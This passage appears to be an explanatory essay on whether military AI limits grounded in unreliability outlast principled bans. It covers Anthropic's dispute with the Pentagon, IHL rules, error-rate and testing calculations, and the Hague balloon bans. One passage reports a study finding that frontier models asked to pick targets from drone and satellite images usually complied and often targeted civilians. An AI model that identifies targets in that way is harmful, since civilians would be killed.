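# Reliability-Based and Categorical Limits on Military AI, and Which Kind Lasts

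## What is the difference between a reliability-based limit and a categorical one?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Treaties, national policies and company contracts limit these uses. Some people defend the limits by arguing that the machines still make too many mistakes, while others argue that a machine should never make certain decisions, however reliable it is.

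Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gave both kinds of reason in one document. In February 2026 it was in dispute with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), issued by its chief executive on 26 February, named two uses that Anthropic would not permit. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". About fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement, he wrote only that today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons may yet prove critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but the statement contains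 no similar offer to help make mass surveillance acceptable.

The weapons clause is a reliability-based limit, meaning that it is justified by what a technology cannot yet do safely or accurately. It no longer applies once the error rate falls below some threshold, even if nobody has written the number down. The surveillance clause, at least in its main wording, is a categorical limit, meaning that it is justified by a principle that holds however well the technology performs. The test for telling them apart is whether the reason for the limit would remain if the machine never made an error.

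The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the laws of war, made the same distinction in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). It divided the ethical objections to autonomous weapons into those based on the technology's limits and those "independent of technological capability". The second kind includes the loss of human agency in decisions to kill and the affront to the dignity of the person targeted. The ICRC thought this kind was more interesting for policy because it is hard to predict how the technology will develop.

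Real opinions are harder to sort. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measured principled opposition by agreement with three statements, one of them that the use of lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. A respondent who agrees because she expects the weapons to kill civilians scores the same on that item as one who would object even if they worked perfectly. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that people in the public debate also conflate moral objections with legitimate doubts about whether the weapons would work.

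### Ground and form

A limit has a ground, which is the reason for it, and a form, which is the rule as written. The ground may be a principle or a technical worry, and the form may be total or conditional. Existing and proposed law contains all four combinations, so a limit's form alone does not show its ground. The examples below all appear in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), though the ICRC does not sort them this way.

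| | Total ban | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical defect as ground** | The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | The exemption in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions for weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must engage a single target object and carry self-destruct and self-deactivation features |
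| **Principle as ground** | The 1995 ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently | The rule against using exploding bullets on people, which leaves explosive rounds lawful against vehicles and equipment |

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has no exceptions, but it stops applying to a weapon once engineers make that weapon predictable, so it covers fewer weapons as engineering improves. By contrast, states banned blinding lasers because of the suffering they cause when they work as intended, so a more accurate one is no more acceptable. The rule on exploding bullets has a condition, but the condition concerns the target, not the quality of the bullet.

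A single rule can also have two grounds. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In its 2026 paper, which deals with law and sets ethics aside, it argues largely from what machines fail to perceive. It says a weapon that works from a generalised description of a target will miss many of the signs that a person is surrendering or wounded. In its 2018 report, the ICRC had moved toward the same prohibition on grounds of agency and dignity. If machines learned to recognise surrender as well as soldiers do, the text of such a treaty would not change, but much of the 2026 argument for it would no longer apply.

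The wording of a limit also matters. The political scientist Frank Sauer points out in *Stepping back from the brink* that a duty to keep meaningful human control over force and a ban on autonomous weapons may amount to the same thing, but they approach the problem differently. A duty of control can suit both people who distrust the machine's accuracy and people who think killing requires a human decision.

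Some grounds for limiting military AI fit neither definition. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, list proliferation, arms races and escalation as strategic concerns, separate from the legal and ethical ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the deaths of soldiers restrain governments from going to war, and that autonomous forces weaken this restraint. Machine speed could also escalate a crisis as easily as calm it. Another ground is concentration of power, because a government that commands machines doesn't need thousands of people who might refuse to carry out its orders. The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) treats a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, as a partial answer to a danger of this kind.

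Unlike principles, these worries are predictions about consequences, so evidence could overturn them. But they concern weapons that work, and they may grow stronger as AI improves, because more capable weapons are more attractive to buy and let fewer people wield more force. Part of Anthropic's case against surveillance is of the same kind. Amodei argued that powerful AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, at massive scale. Weaker software could not do that. His statement therefore combines a principle with a risk that rises with capability.

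### From missile defences to frontier models

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a stored "target profile". The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is, so it includes landmines.

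Equipment that navies have used for decades does too. Horowitz told Schneider that around 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on ships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator turns on an algorithm that picks them out and shoots them down. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons today still attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and almost all have an operator who can intervene.

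The war in Ukraine has pushed autonomy into smaller and more mobile weapons. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so Ukrainian firms have built drones that can finish an attack alone if the link fails in the last kilometre. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, call this "last mile" autonomy and think the worries about it are mostly about reliability. Their example is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose developers trained its software on more than 800,000 images, the equivalent of less than ten hours of film. The comparison is rough, since the developers probably chose the images with care, but the worry that the missile had too little training is a typical reliability objection because more and better training would answer it.

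Wood and colleagues distinguish this from full mission autonomy, in which a system receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. The German firm Helsing has tested software that flew a Gripen fighter in simulated combat against a piloted one, while a human on board supervised. The collective behaviour of a swarm, in which many drones coordinate with each other, may be too alien for a person to oversee as it happens.

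Most frontier models run in data centres, and Horowitz argues that a model that works only through the cloud can hardly power a weapon that must keep fighting after it loses its connection. Anthropic rejects the idea that cloud models and autonomous weapons can be separated so cleanly. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a small vision program on the drone can make the split-second judgements while larger models elsewhere do the work that leads up to the strike. Researchers have begun to test frontier models on targeting itself. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models asked to find targets in drone and satellite images usually complied, and often targeted civilians.

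Many military uses of AI involve no autonomous weapon. Decision-support systems gather data and advise people, who then decide. Wood and colleagues, drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe how Israel's Lavender system scores individuals on signs such as phone contacts and frequent changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets. Its companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. The US military's Maven Smart System gives commanders a combined picture of the battlefield and may increasingly recommend courses of action. Horowitz considers rogue drones less of a danger than automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its reliability warrants, especially among senior leaders. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a related fear voiced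 at a Washington hearing that people will not have time to check what the software proposes.

A limit on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that list targets for a person to approve. How serious that gap is depends on the reason for the limit. If the concern is error, human approval is only as good a safeguard as the person's time and information allow. Someone who objects to machines deciding who dies may find hurried approval of a machine's list almost as bad as no approval.

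The terms remain in dispute. US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call this the most commonly cited definition, but note that autonomy is a spectrum and that no accepted standard marks where "fully autonomous" begins. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also finds no agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons". Horowitz complains that nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous" weapons. This vagueness is a particular problem for categorical limits. A principle that no machine may select and attack anything would outlaw the Phalanx missile defence system. Advocates who want to allow such defences need a narrower principle,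 usually that machines must not choose human beings as targets.

### The law that any weapon must meet

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already constrains all of these systems. Its central rule, distinction, allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. The law also protects combatants who have surrendered or been left defenceless by wounds. Applying the rule takes context, because acts that look the same on camera can have different legal consequences. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes part in the fighting.

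Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker has to make that judgement beforehand. For an autonomous weapon, this means assessing, when it is activated, every strike it might make across the whole area and period of its operation. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

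States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, must also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 requires them to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a weapon needs a new review if the way it selects targets changes, even if its own learning software made the change. Reviewers therefore need evidence of how the system behaves in expected use, and a reliability-based limit can take effect at this stage without a new treaty.

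Lawyers disagree about which kind of limit these rules set. The ICRC stresses that the rules bind people, who must make the legal judgements themselves and cannot delegate them to a machine. On that reading, better sensors do not remove the duty. Horowitz agrees that humans are responsible, and says a commander answers for an autonomous weapon just as for a bow and arrow. But he concludes that the remaining question is when the weapon performs at least as well as existing ones. Rosert and Sauer favour a ban, and they worry that campaigners invite this argument when they base their case on distinction, because doing so implies that a weapon able to tell soldiers from civilians would be acceptable. They would rather base the case on human dignity, which soldiers have too.

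### Three senses of durability

Rosert and Sauer call the argument from dignity "more durable" and say that the argument from distinction has a "possible expiration date". They are describing how long a justification lasts, but a limit's legal force and observance can also last. Its legal force lasts while the treaty, statute or contract clause still binds its parties, and its observance lasts while those parties comply in practice. Its justification lasts while the reason for it still holds and still persuades. The Washington think tank CNAS was also concerned with justification when it warned, in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), that rapid change is a major problem for any ban based on the technology of the day.

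The three do not always occur together. An army may ignore a treaty that remains in force, or follow a rule whose original reason few people remember. A company may keep defending a limit that applies to less and less military work. For example, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic by September 2026.

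The fact that states have obeyed a limit is also poor evidence that its basis made it last. The ban on blinding lasers rests on a principle and has held, but the ICRC attributes the full compliance partly to timing, since states agreed to the ban before anyone had fielded the weapon and no army had to give up something it relied on. Autonomous weapons that attack objects are already in service, but the ICRC argues that those that target people can still be banned before armies come to depend on them.

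## When does a limit based on unreliability expire?

How long a reliability-based limit lasts depends on how fast errors fall and how far they have to fall. Suppose a weapon strikes the wrong target in a share e₀ of its attacks today, and engineers halve that share every h years. After t years the error rate is e₀ × 2^(−t/h). The limit lapses when this rate reaches the threshold, which happens at

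t = h × log₂(e₀ / threshold)

The logarithm is the number of times today's error rate must halve to reach the threshold, and h is the time each halving takes. If the rate starts at 5% and halves every year, it reaches 1% after about 2.3 years and 0.1% after about 5.6. The figures here are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon.

| Threshold (starting from 5%) | Halving every 6 months | Halving every year | Halving every 2 years |
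|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.1% | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 0.01% | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 17.9 years |

The pace of improvement affects how long a limit lasts more than the strictness of the standard does. If progress is half as fast, the limit lasts twice as long, but a standard ten times stricter adds only the time it takes the error rate to halve 3.3 times. If errors halve yearly, a negotiator who secures a maximum error rate of 0.1% instead of 1% gains a little over three years.

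The model depends on the error rate continuing to halve. If some mistakes come from facts that no sensor can detect, the error rate could level off above the threshold, and the limit would never lapse. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that the common-sense reasoning needed to tell fighters from civilians was probably beyond computation. He wrote that long before today's AI models existed, and a limit based on such a forecast would lapse if the forecast proved wrong.

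### Choosing the threshold

International humanitarian law sets no permitted rate of mistaken attacks, so in practice the state that wants the weapon chooses the standard when its own lawyers and testers review the weapon. It can pick an absolute standard, such as one mistake in a thousand attacks, or it can compare the machine with the soldiers who would otherwise do the job. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers may still fail an absolute standard. Because soldiers also kill many civilians, a machine that does so may pass the comparison.

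The case for comparison starts from the human record. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations (unrelated to the think tank CNAS), found that misidentification lay behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one incident, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one and injuring four, all aged between six and seventeen. The legal scholars Trabucco and Heller explain the mistake in *Beyond the Ban*. There had been earlier attacks in the area, and the girls were not wearing their headscarves because they were using them to carry the grass.

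But these findings do not supply a threshold. CNA's figure is a share of casualties, whereas the model requires mistakes as a share of attacks, which depends on how many attacks went right. Trabucco and Heller also overstate the figure's scope, giving it as nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war, although CNA counted only those that US forces caused. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared machines with soldiers, and they propose doing so task by task, starting with the mental steps that each legal rule requires.

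Any comparison must also specify which soldiers the machine is compared with. If a disciplined unit errs in 0.5% of attacks and a poor one in 2%, the machine in the yearly-halving example overtakes the poor unit after 1.3 years and the disciplined one after 3.3. Soldiers can improve too. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations, for example by studying normal civilian activity in an area beforehand. CNA found that these changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. If soldiers start at a 1% error rate and halve it every four years, the machine needs 3.1 years to catch them, compared with 2.3 if they stay at 1%.

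Anyone setting an error threshold also has to specify what it is a percentage of. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a doorway security system that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. Suppose a detector with a 5% error rate in both directions scans 10,000 people, of whom 100 are armed. It flags 95 of the armed people and 495 of the 9,900 unarmed ones, so 84% of the people it flags have no weapon. In a trench where almost everyone is armed, the same detector would rarely flag an unarmed person, but a rule that required only an error rate "below 5%" would treat the two cases alike.

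A reliability-based limit seldom expires all at once. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction regulates how weapons are used, so it can limit when and where a commander may deploy an autonomous weapon but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Wood and colleagues likewise hold that an objection to one military AI system may not apply to another. CNA suggests starting in settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater and in air defence. The limit may already have lapsed for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but could hold for years in a crowded city.

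### The claim that machines could behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded, thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives several reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if the enemy then destroys it. It feels no fear or anger. It could carry sensors that see better than human eyes and combine more information before it shoots. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. Researchers think this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also record and report violations.

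Arkin also relied on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and about 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say that they would.

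The survey shows that soldiers' conduct could improve considerably, but it measured attitudes and admitted misconduct, not how often attacks hit the wrong people. Most of Arkin's reasons also explain why soldiers fail but don't show that machines would succeed. A robot without fear would still have to tell a farmer from a fighter, which Arkin listed among the "daunting problems" that remained. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. Some of the crimes he described resulted from pressure from superiors, such as demands for a high body count. A robot would not prevent those crimes unless its designers let it refuse orders, which Arkin acknowledged armies may be reluctant to allow.

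The US government made a related argument in April 2018 to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) described five ways in which autonomy could reduce civilian harm:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves if they miss or are no longer needed
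- AI that helps commanders notice civilians, for instance in surveillance video
- software that predicts the damage a strike will do
- automated identification, tracking and engagement of targets
- robots and sensors that give troops under fire more time before they shoot back

One of its examples was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper concluded that states should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

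Much of this evidence concerns weapons that accurately hit a target a person has already chosen. The laser-guided bombs, for example, made the strike on the bridge more precise, but people had selected the bridge. The CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and attack armoured vehicles, is closer to machine selection. But the paper does not report how often the weapon picks the wrong vehicle, and it gives no comparable example of a weapon that distinguishes between people.

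### From "not yet" to a duty

Rosert and Sauer worried that people who object to a weapon because it makes errors concede that an accurate one would be acceptable. By the same reasoning, an army may even be obliged to use a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but also wrote that if robots could reduce civilian deaths, this could create a "moral requirement" to use them. Arkin (2015) defended the second claim by analogy. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, had described using precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative, and Arkin thought the use of a more discriminating autonomous weapon should be seen the same way.

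*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) uses three imagined cases to argue that using autonomous weapons can go from permissible to obligatory. In the first, an officer fighting a just war must capture a position, and the only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians. The officer also has autonomous weapons that reliably distinguish civilians, and Kahn, a philosopher, judges that using them is permissible. In the second case, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of civilians, and Kahn thinks the officer must use the weapons. The third case adds a disciplined company that would probably obey the law. Kahn thinks the officer must still choose the weapons if they are even better at sparing civilians and nothing else outweighs that advantage. He concedes that in 2022 there were few if any settings in which machines could be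 expected to do better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

A legal version of this argument rests on the duty to take precautions, which under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I covers the choice of weapons and methods. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons hit the wrong people less often than other weapons, using them may become one of those precautions. Trabucco and Heller write more firmly that states with such weapons "will be legally required" to choose them where they comply better with the law. But the duty covers only feasible choices. It doesn't oblige a state to buy the weapons, and a commander may need the available ones for another task.

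The argument also holds only if the number of attacks stays the same. If soldiers with a 1% error rate would have carried out 5,000 attacks, they would have made 50 errors. If cheap autonomous weapons made 100,000 attacks possible, they would make 100 errors, twice as many, even with an error rate of 0.1%. Comparing error rates can therefore show which weapon is better for a given attack, but not whether an army that has it will harm fewer civilians.

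Some opponents reject the step to a duty no matter how accurate the machines become. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) rejects it on grounds of human choice and dignity.

### Why proof takes longer than progress

The threshold model treats the error rate as a known number, but testers can only estimate it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, give a formula for the simplest test, in which the system must never fail. If a system succeeds in any one trial with probability R, it succeeds in n independent trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the testers need a run so long that a worse system would complete it with a probability below 1 − C. This gives

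n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% (R = 0.999, C = 0.95) takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes almost 30,000. Making the standard ten times stricter therefore requires about ten times as many trials, whereas in the threshold model it added a few years.

Systems that meet the threshold often fail such a test. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, gets through 2,995 trials without an error only about 22% of the time. Even at 0.01%, it fails about one attempt in four. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a true error rate near 0.0035%. In the yearly-halving example, the weapon meets the 0.1% threshold after 5.6 years but takes about 10.5 years to reach a 90% chance of passing.

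Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials, and the weapon with a 0.05% failure rate passes it about 31% of the time. But testers cannot let the developer repeat the test until the weapon passes, because a weapon exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing the original test by luck, and ten attempts raise that chance to about 40%.

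Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a fatality rate at the human level to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Safety gets harder to measure as the cars get safer, because fatal accidents become rarer.

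Companies gathered much of the evidence on driverless cars by putting them on the road. According to IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, Waymo's cars covered about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. In 2020 they covered only 74,000, all in Phoenix. At the 2024 pace, it would take seven years to reach 275 million miles. An army that gathered evidence this way would have to attack people to do it. It would also often struggle to judge the results, because a mistaken strike behind enemy lines may be harder to detect than a car crash.

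### When conditions differ from the test

The 2,995 trials count as evidence only if they are independent and resemble future combat. Suppose a weapon errs 0.05% of the time in familiar conditions and 5% of the time in unfamiliar ones, such as smoke or a type of vehicle missing from its training data. If 2% of its attacks are in unfamiliar conditions, its overall error rate is about 0.15%, which is above the threshold even though its error rate on the test range was half the threshold.

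The software changes too. Under the threshold model, engineers keep improving the weapon, but each change to how it selects targets makes the old trials weaker evidence about the new version. CNA expected traditional testing to be unsuitable for systems that adapt over time. If a full test takes a year and the developer updates the software every six months, the developer replaces each version before the testers finish with it.

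An enemy makes conditions worse for a weapon on purpose. CNA cites a study in which early self-driving cars crashed five times as often as conventional ones because they did not anticipate other people's bad driving, although they were never at fault. The number is doubtful, since Kalra and Paddock cite work suggesting that Google's cars may have had fewer minor crashes. But the other drivers weren't trying to cause a collision. An enemy who learns that a weapon mistakes one kind of civilian truck for a military one, or ignores fighters who carry farm tools, can recreate that situation as often as they like. The weapon's average error rate on the test range then matters less than its error rate in the worst situation the enemy can arrange.

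Trabucco and Heller reply that fighters have always tricked human soldiers by posing as civilians, and that nobody has established whether humans or machines are easier to fool. Their point is fair, but machines differ from soldiers in that a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy.

Correlated errors can also occur without deliberate tricks. If a hundred soldiers look at an ambiguous vehicle, some will probably judge it correctly, but a hundred drones running the same model on similar images will tend to make the same decision. If errors are independent and occur in 0.1% of attacks, an army that carries out 100,000 attacks will usually make between 80 and 120 mistakes. If the drones share a flaw, the long-run average may be no higher, but the army could make hardly any mistakes for months and then hundreds in a week after entering a region where the buses look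 like troop carriers.

Soldiers share weaknesses as well. Trabucco and Heller describe research showing that people in combat are biased towards identifying an unknown vehicle as hostile. A shared flaw is easier to fix in identical software, because engineers who find it can correct every copy, while armies have to retrain people one by one. But the early mistakes may happen too quickly for engineers to find the flaw first.

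The test is also weaker when results are correlated. Running the same scene 2,995 times, or once on each of 2,995 drones with the same software, is closer to one trial than to 2,995. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each scenario and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. If testers run each scenario 30 times and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 2,995 trials are then equivalent to roughly 440 independent ones, which support a claim of an error rate below about 0.7% rather than 0.1%.

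### Who has to prove it

Because the evidence is often inconclusive, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Kalra and Paddock assume that a self-driving car is no safer than a human driver and require data to disprove it. A regulator could instead presume that the machine is safe until someone proves otherwise.

Who has the burden of proof makes a large difference even after a substantial test. Suppose a weapon goes through 1,000 independent trials, the maximum permitted failure rate is 0.1%, and whoever has the burden must reach 95% confidence. If the deployer must prove that the weapon meets the limit, even zero failures are not enough. If the objector must prove that it does not, even three failures, triple the permitted rate, are not enough, because a weapon exactly at the limit would fail three or more times in about 8% of such tests. Any result from zero to three failures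 therefore keeps the weapon out of service under the first rule and allows it under the second.

Opponents of a ban usually put the burden of proof on those who object to the weapons. The lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) warned that a ban based on speculation about future weapons could forfeit weapons that would harm fewer civilians. Trabucco and Heller argue that the mere possibility of machines outperforming soldiers "alone justifies moving beyond the ban". These are good arguments against stopping research, since a state that stops will never learn whether the machines could have been better. They are much weaker as arguments for fielding a particular weapon, because they rely on what machines might do rather than on test results.

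Arkin holds that states may not use autonomous weapons until they have shown that the weapons achieve adequate distinction and proportionality, which places the burden of proof on the deployer. But he also thinks that anyone who wants new law must first show that existing law is inadequate.

The deployer is better placed to carry the burden of proof when deciding whether to field a weapon. It has the software, the test range and the results, which it may classify, whereas outsiders may learn of a flaw only after the weapon has killed someone. The drawback is that a weapon that really is safer than soldiers may wait years for approval, while civilians die from human mistakes it would have avoided. If the permitted error rate is too low for any feasible test to verify, the deployer can never meet the burden, and a limit based on unreliability becomes a permanent ban in practice. Defenders of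 the weapons can fairly point out that soldiers have never had to pass such a test.

Starting with easier missions, as CNA proposes, is a lower-risk way to collect evidence. It works less well as a way to progress to harder missions, because a reviewer would learn very little from thousands of error-free interceptions over open sea about how often the same software would misidentify people in a town.

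## What happened to older arms limits that rested on technical shortcomings?

Governments argued about limits based on technical shortcomings long before they worried about autonomous weapons. In 1899 they banned bombing from balloons for five years, after an American delegate pointed out that nobody could aim the bombs. Just over a century later they considered allowing cluster munitions that failed less than 1% of the time. Neither case was simply one of a limit standing until engineers reached a threshold.

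### The ban on bombing from balloons

At the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. Hardly any army had tried it. When Austria sent balloons carrying explosives against Venice in 1849, the wind blew some of them back over the Austrian lines. In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) found no record of even an experiment between the mid-1850s and the conference.

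Some delegates objected on principle. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael compared the method to treachery because the troops below could not guard against it. The sub-commission on weapons voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban. A week later, Captain William Crozier of the US Army, who had voted for the ban, asked that it last only five years.

In a speech reproduced in Hull's *Warfare in the Air* (1908), Crozier supported a temporary ban on using balloons as weapons. The balloons of the day could not steer and could carry little, he said, and their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on combatants and non-combatants alike. But a perfected balloon might strike at the critical point of a battle, confine the destruction to that point and shorten the war. The delegates had no experience of such a machine, so he thought they should not ban it forever. If the faults persisted,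 they could extend the ban later. Arkin's case for a moratorium on autonomous weapons follows similar reasoning.

The Russian delegate sought a ten-year term for the 1899 declaration, but the conference unanimously adopted five years. The declaration covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". It applied only in wars between its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia all ratified it, and it expired on 4 September 1905.

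By the time of the second conference, in 1907, the French airship *La Patrie* could steer and had carried the prime minister around Paris. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years. Britain moved to extend it until the end of a third peace conference, which Hull expected to be at least seven years away. The amended text passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. France, Germany and Russia voted against it. Japan abstained, explaining that it saw little use in being bound towards some powers while it had to keep preparing for war with the others.

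The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Britain and the United States ratified the 1907 declaration, while France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia never signed it. Ted Richard, a US military lawyer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that both ratifying countries had negligible military air programmes at the time. France led the world in the air, Germany had a significant airship fleet and Russia was expanding quickly. Russia had proposed the permanent ban in 1899, when, by Royse's account, its own airship efforts had failed, but in 1907 it opposed even a temporary one.

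The third conference never met because the First World War broke out. The 1907 declaration therefore never expired, but it has never governed a war. In 1912 newspapers reported that an Italian airship had dropped a bomb on a town near Tripoli and killed four non-combatants. An editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, explained that the declaration bound neither side because Italy had not signed it. German aircraft bombed London during the First World War. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". Arthur Harris, who had commanded Britain's bombers, concluded after the Second World War that there was "no international law at all" on the use of aircraft in war. Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, considered Harris more right than wrong.

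The declaration still legally binds the United States and China. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party, and Ukraine has begun sending balloons with explosives and attack drones into Russia. Richard wants the United States to withdraw formally so that it can use such weapons without anyone accusing it of breaking the law. The ban has thus kept its legal force for more than a century, even though states have hardly observed it and its original justification disappeared long ago.

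### Did the time limit end the ban?

The 1899 ban ended because its term ran out, but the powers may have intended it to be temporary from the start. Royse thought so, arguing that no state in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that delegates accepted the balloon ban because they lost nothing by it. France, Britain and Romania had all opposed making it permanent. Holls, a member of the US delegation, wrote in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that the five-year term preserved "liberty of action" in case of new inventions. The US Army was already paying $50,000 towards Samuel Langley's attempt to build a man-carrying aeroplane, and Royse suspected that this work prompted Crozier's motion.

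Royse was inferring motives and had a general theory to defend, so the 1907 declaration is better evidence for his view. It contained the same prohibition, in practice with no end date, and it restrained nobody. The powers with airships did not join, and under the declaration's terms it did not bind the other parties in any war those powers entered.

The comparison is imperfect, though. France and Germany could decline to sign in 1907 only because the first ban had lapsed. If they had accepted a permanent ban, they would have had to renounce it publicly to leave. The time limit made leaving easy, but they probably wanted to leave because of the airships.

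The ban also lapsed before anyone had shown that bombs would hit the people the crew was aiming at, which was Crozier's condition. The reports that reached The Hague in 1907, as Hull describes them, concerned speed and steering. An airship that can reach an enemy city is useful to an army even if its bombs land in the wrong street. Air forces destroyed much of Coventry and Cologne decades before laser-guided bombs offered anything like the precision Crozier had imagined. The balloon ban failed when the weapon became useful, well before it became accurate. Autonomous weapons could follow the same course if armies find them useful before they are accurate.

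A rule that did not depend on the state of technology lasted somewhat better, though it protected few of the people at risk. In 1907 France persuaded the conference to add the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns. That rule bound Italy and Turkey in 1912. But it protected only undefended places, and in its 1940 manual the US Army interpreted the law as allowing aircraft to attack "defended places".

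### Cluster munitions and the 1% goal

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. It harms civilians during an attack because it covers a wide area, and for years afterwards because some bomblets lie unexploded until someone disturbs them. The dud rate is the share of bomblets that fail to explode as intended and remain dangerous.

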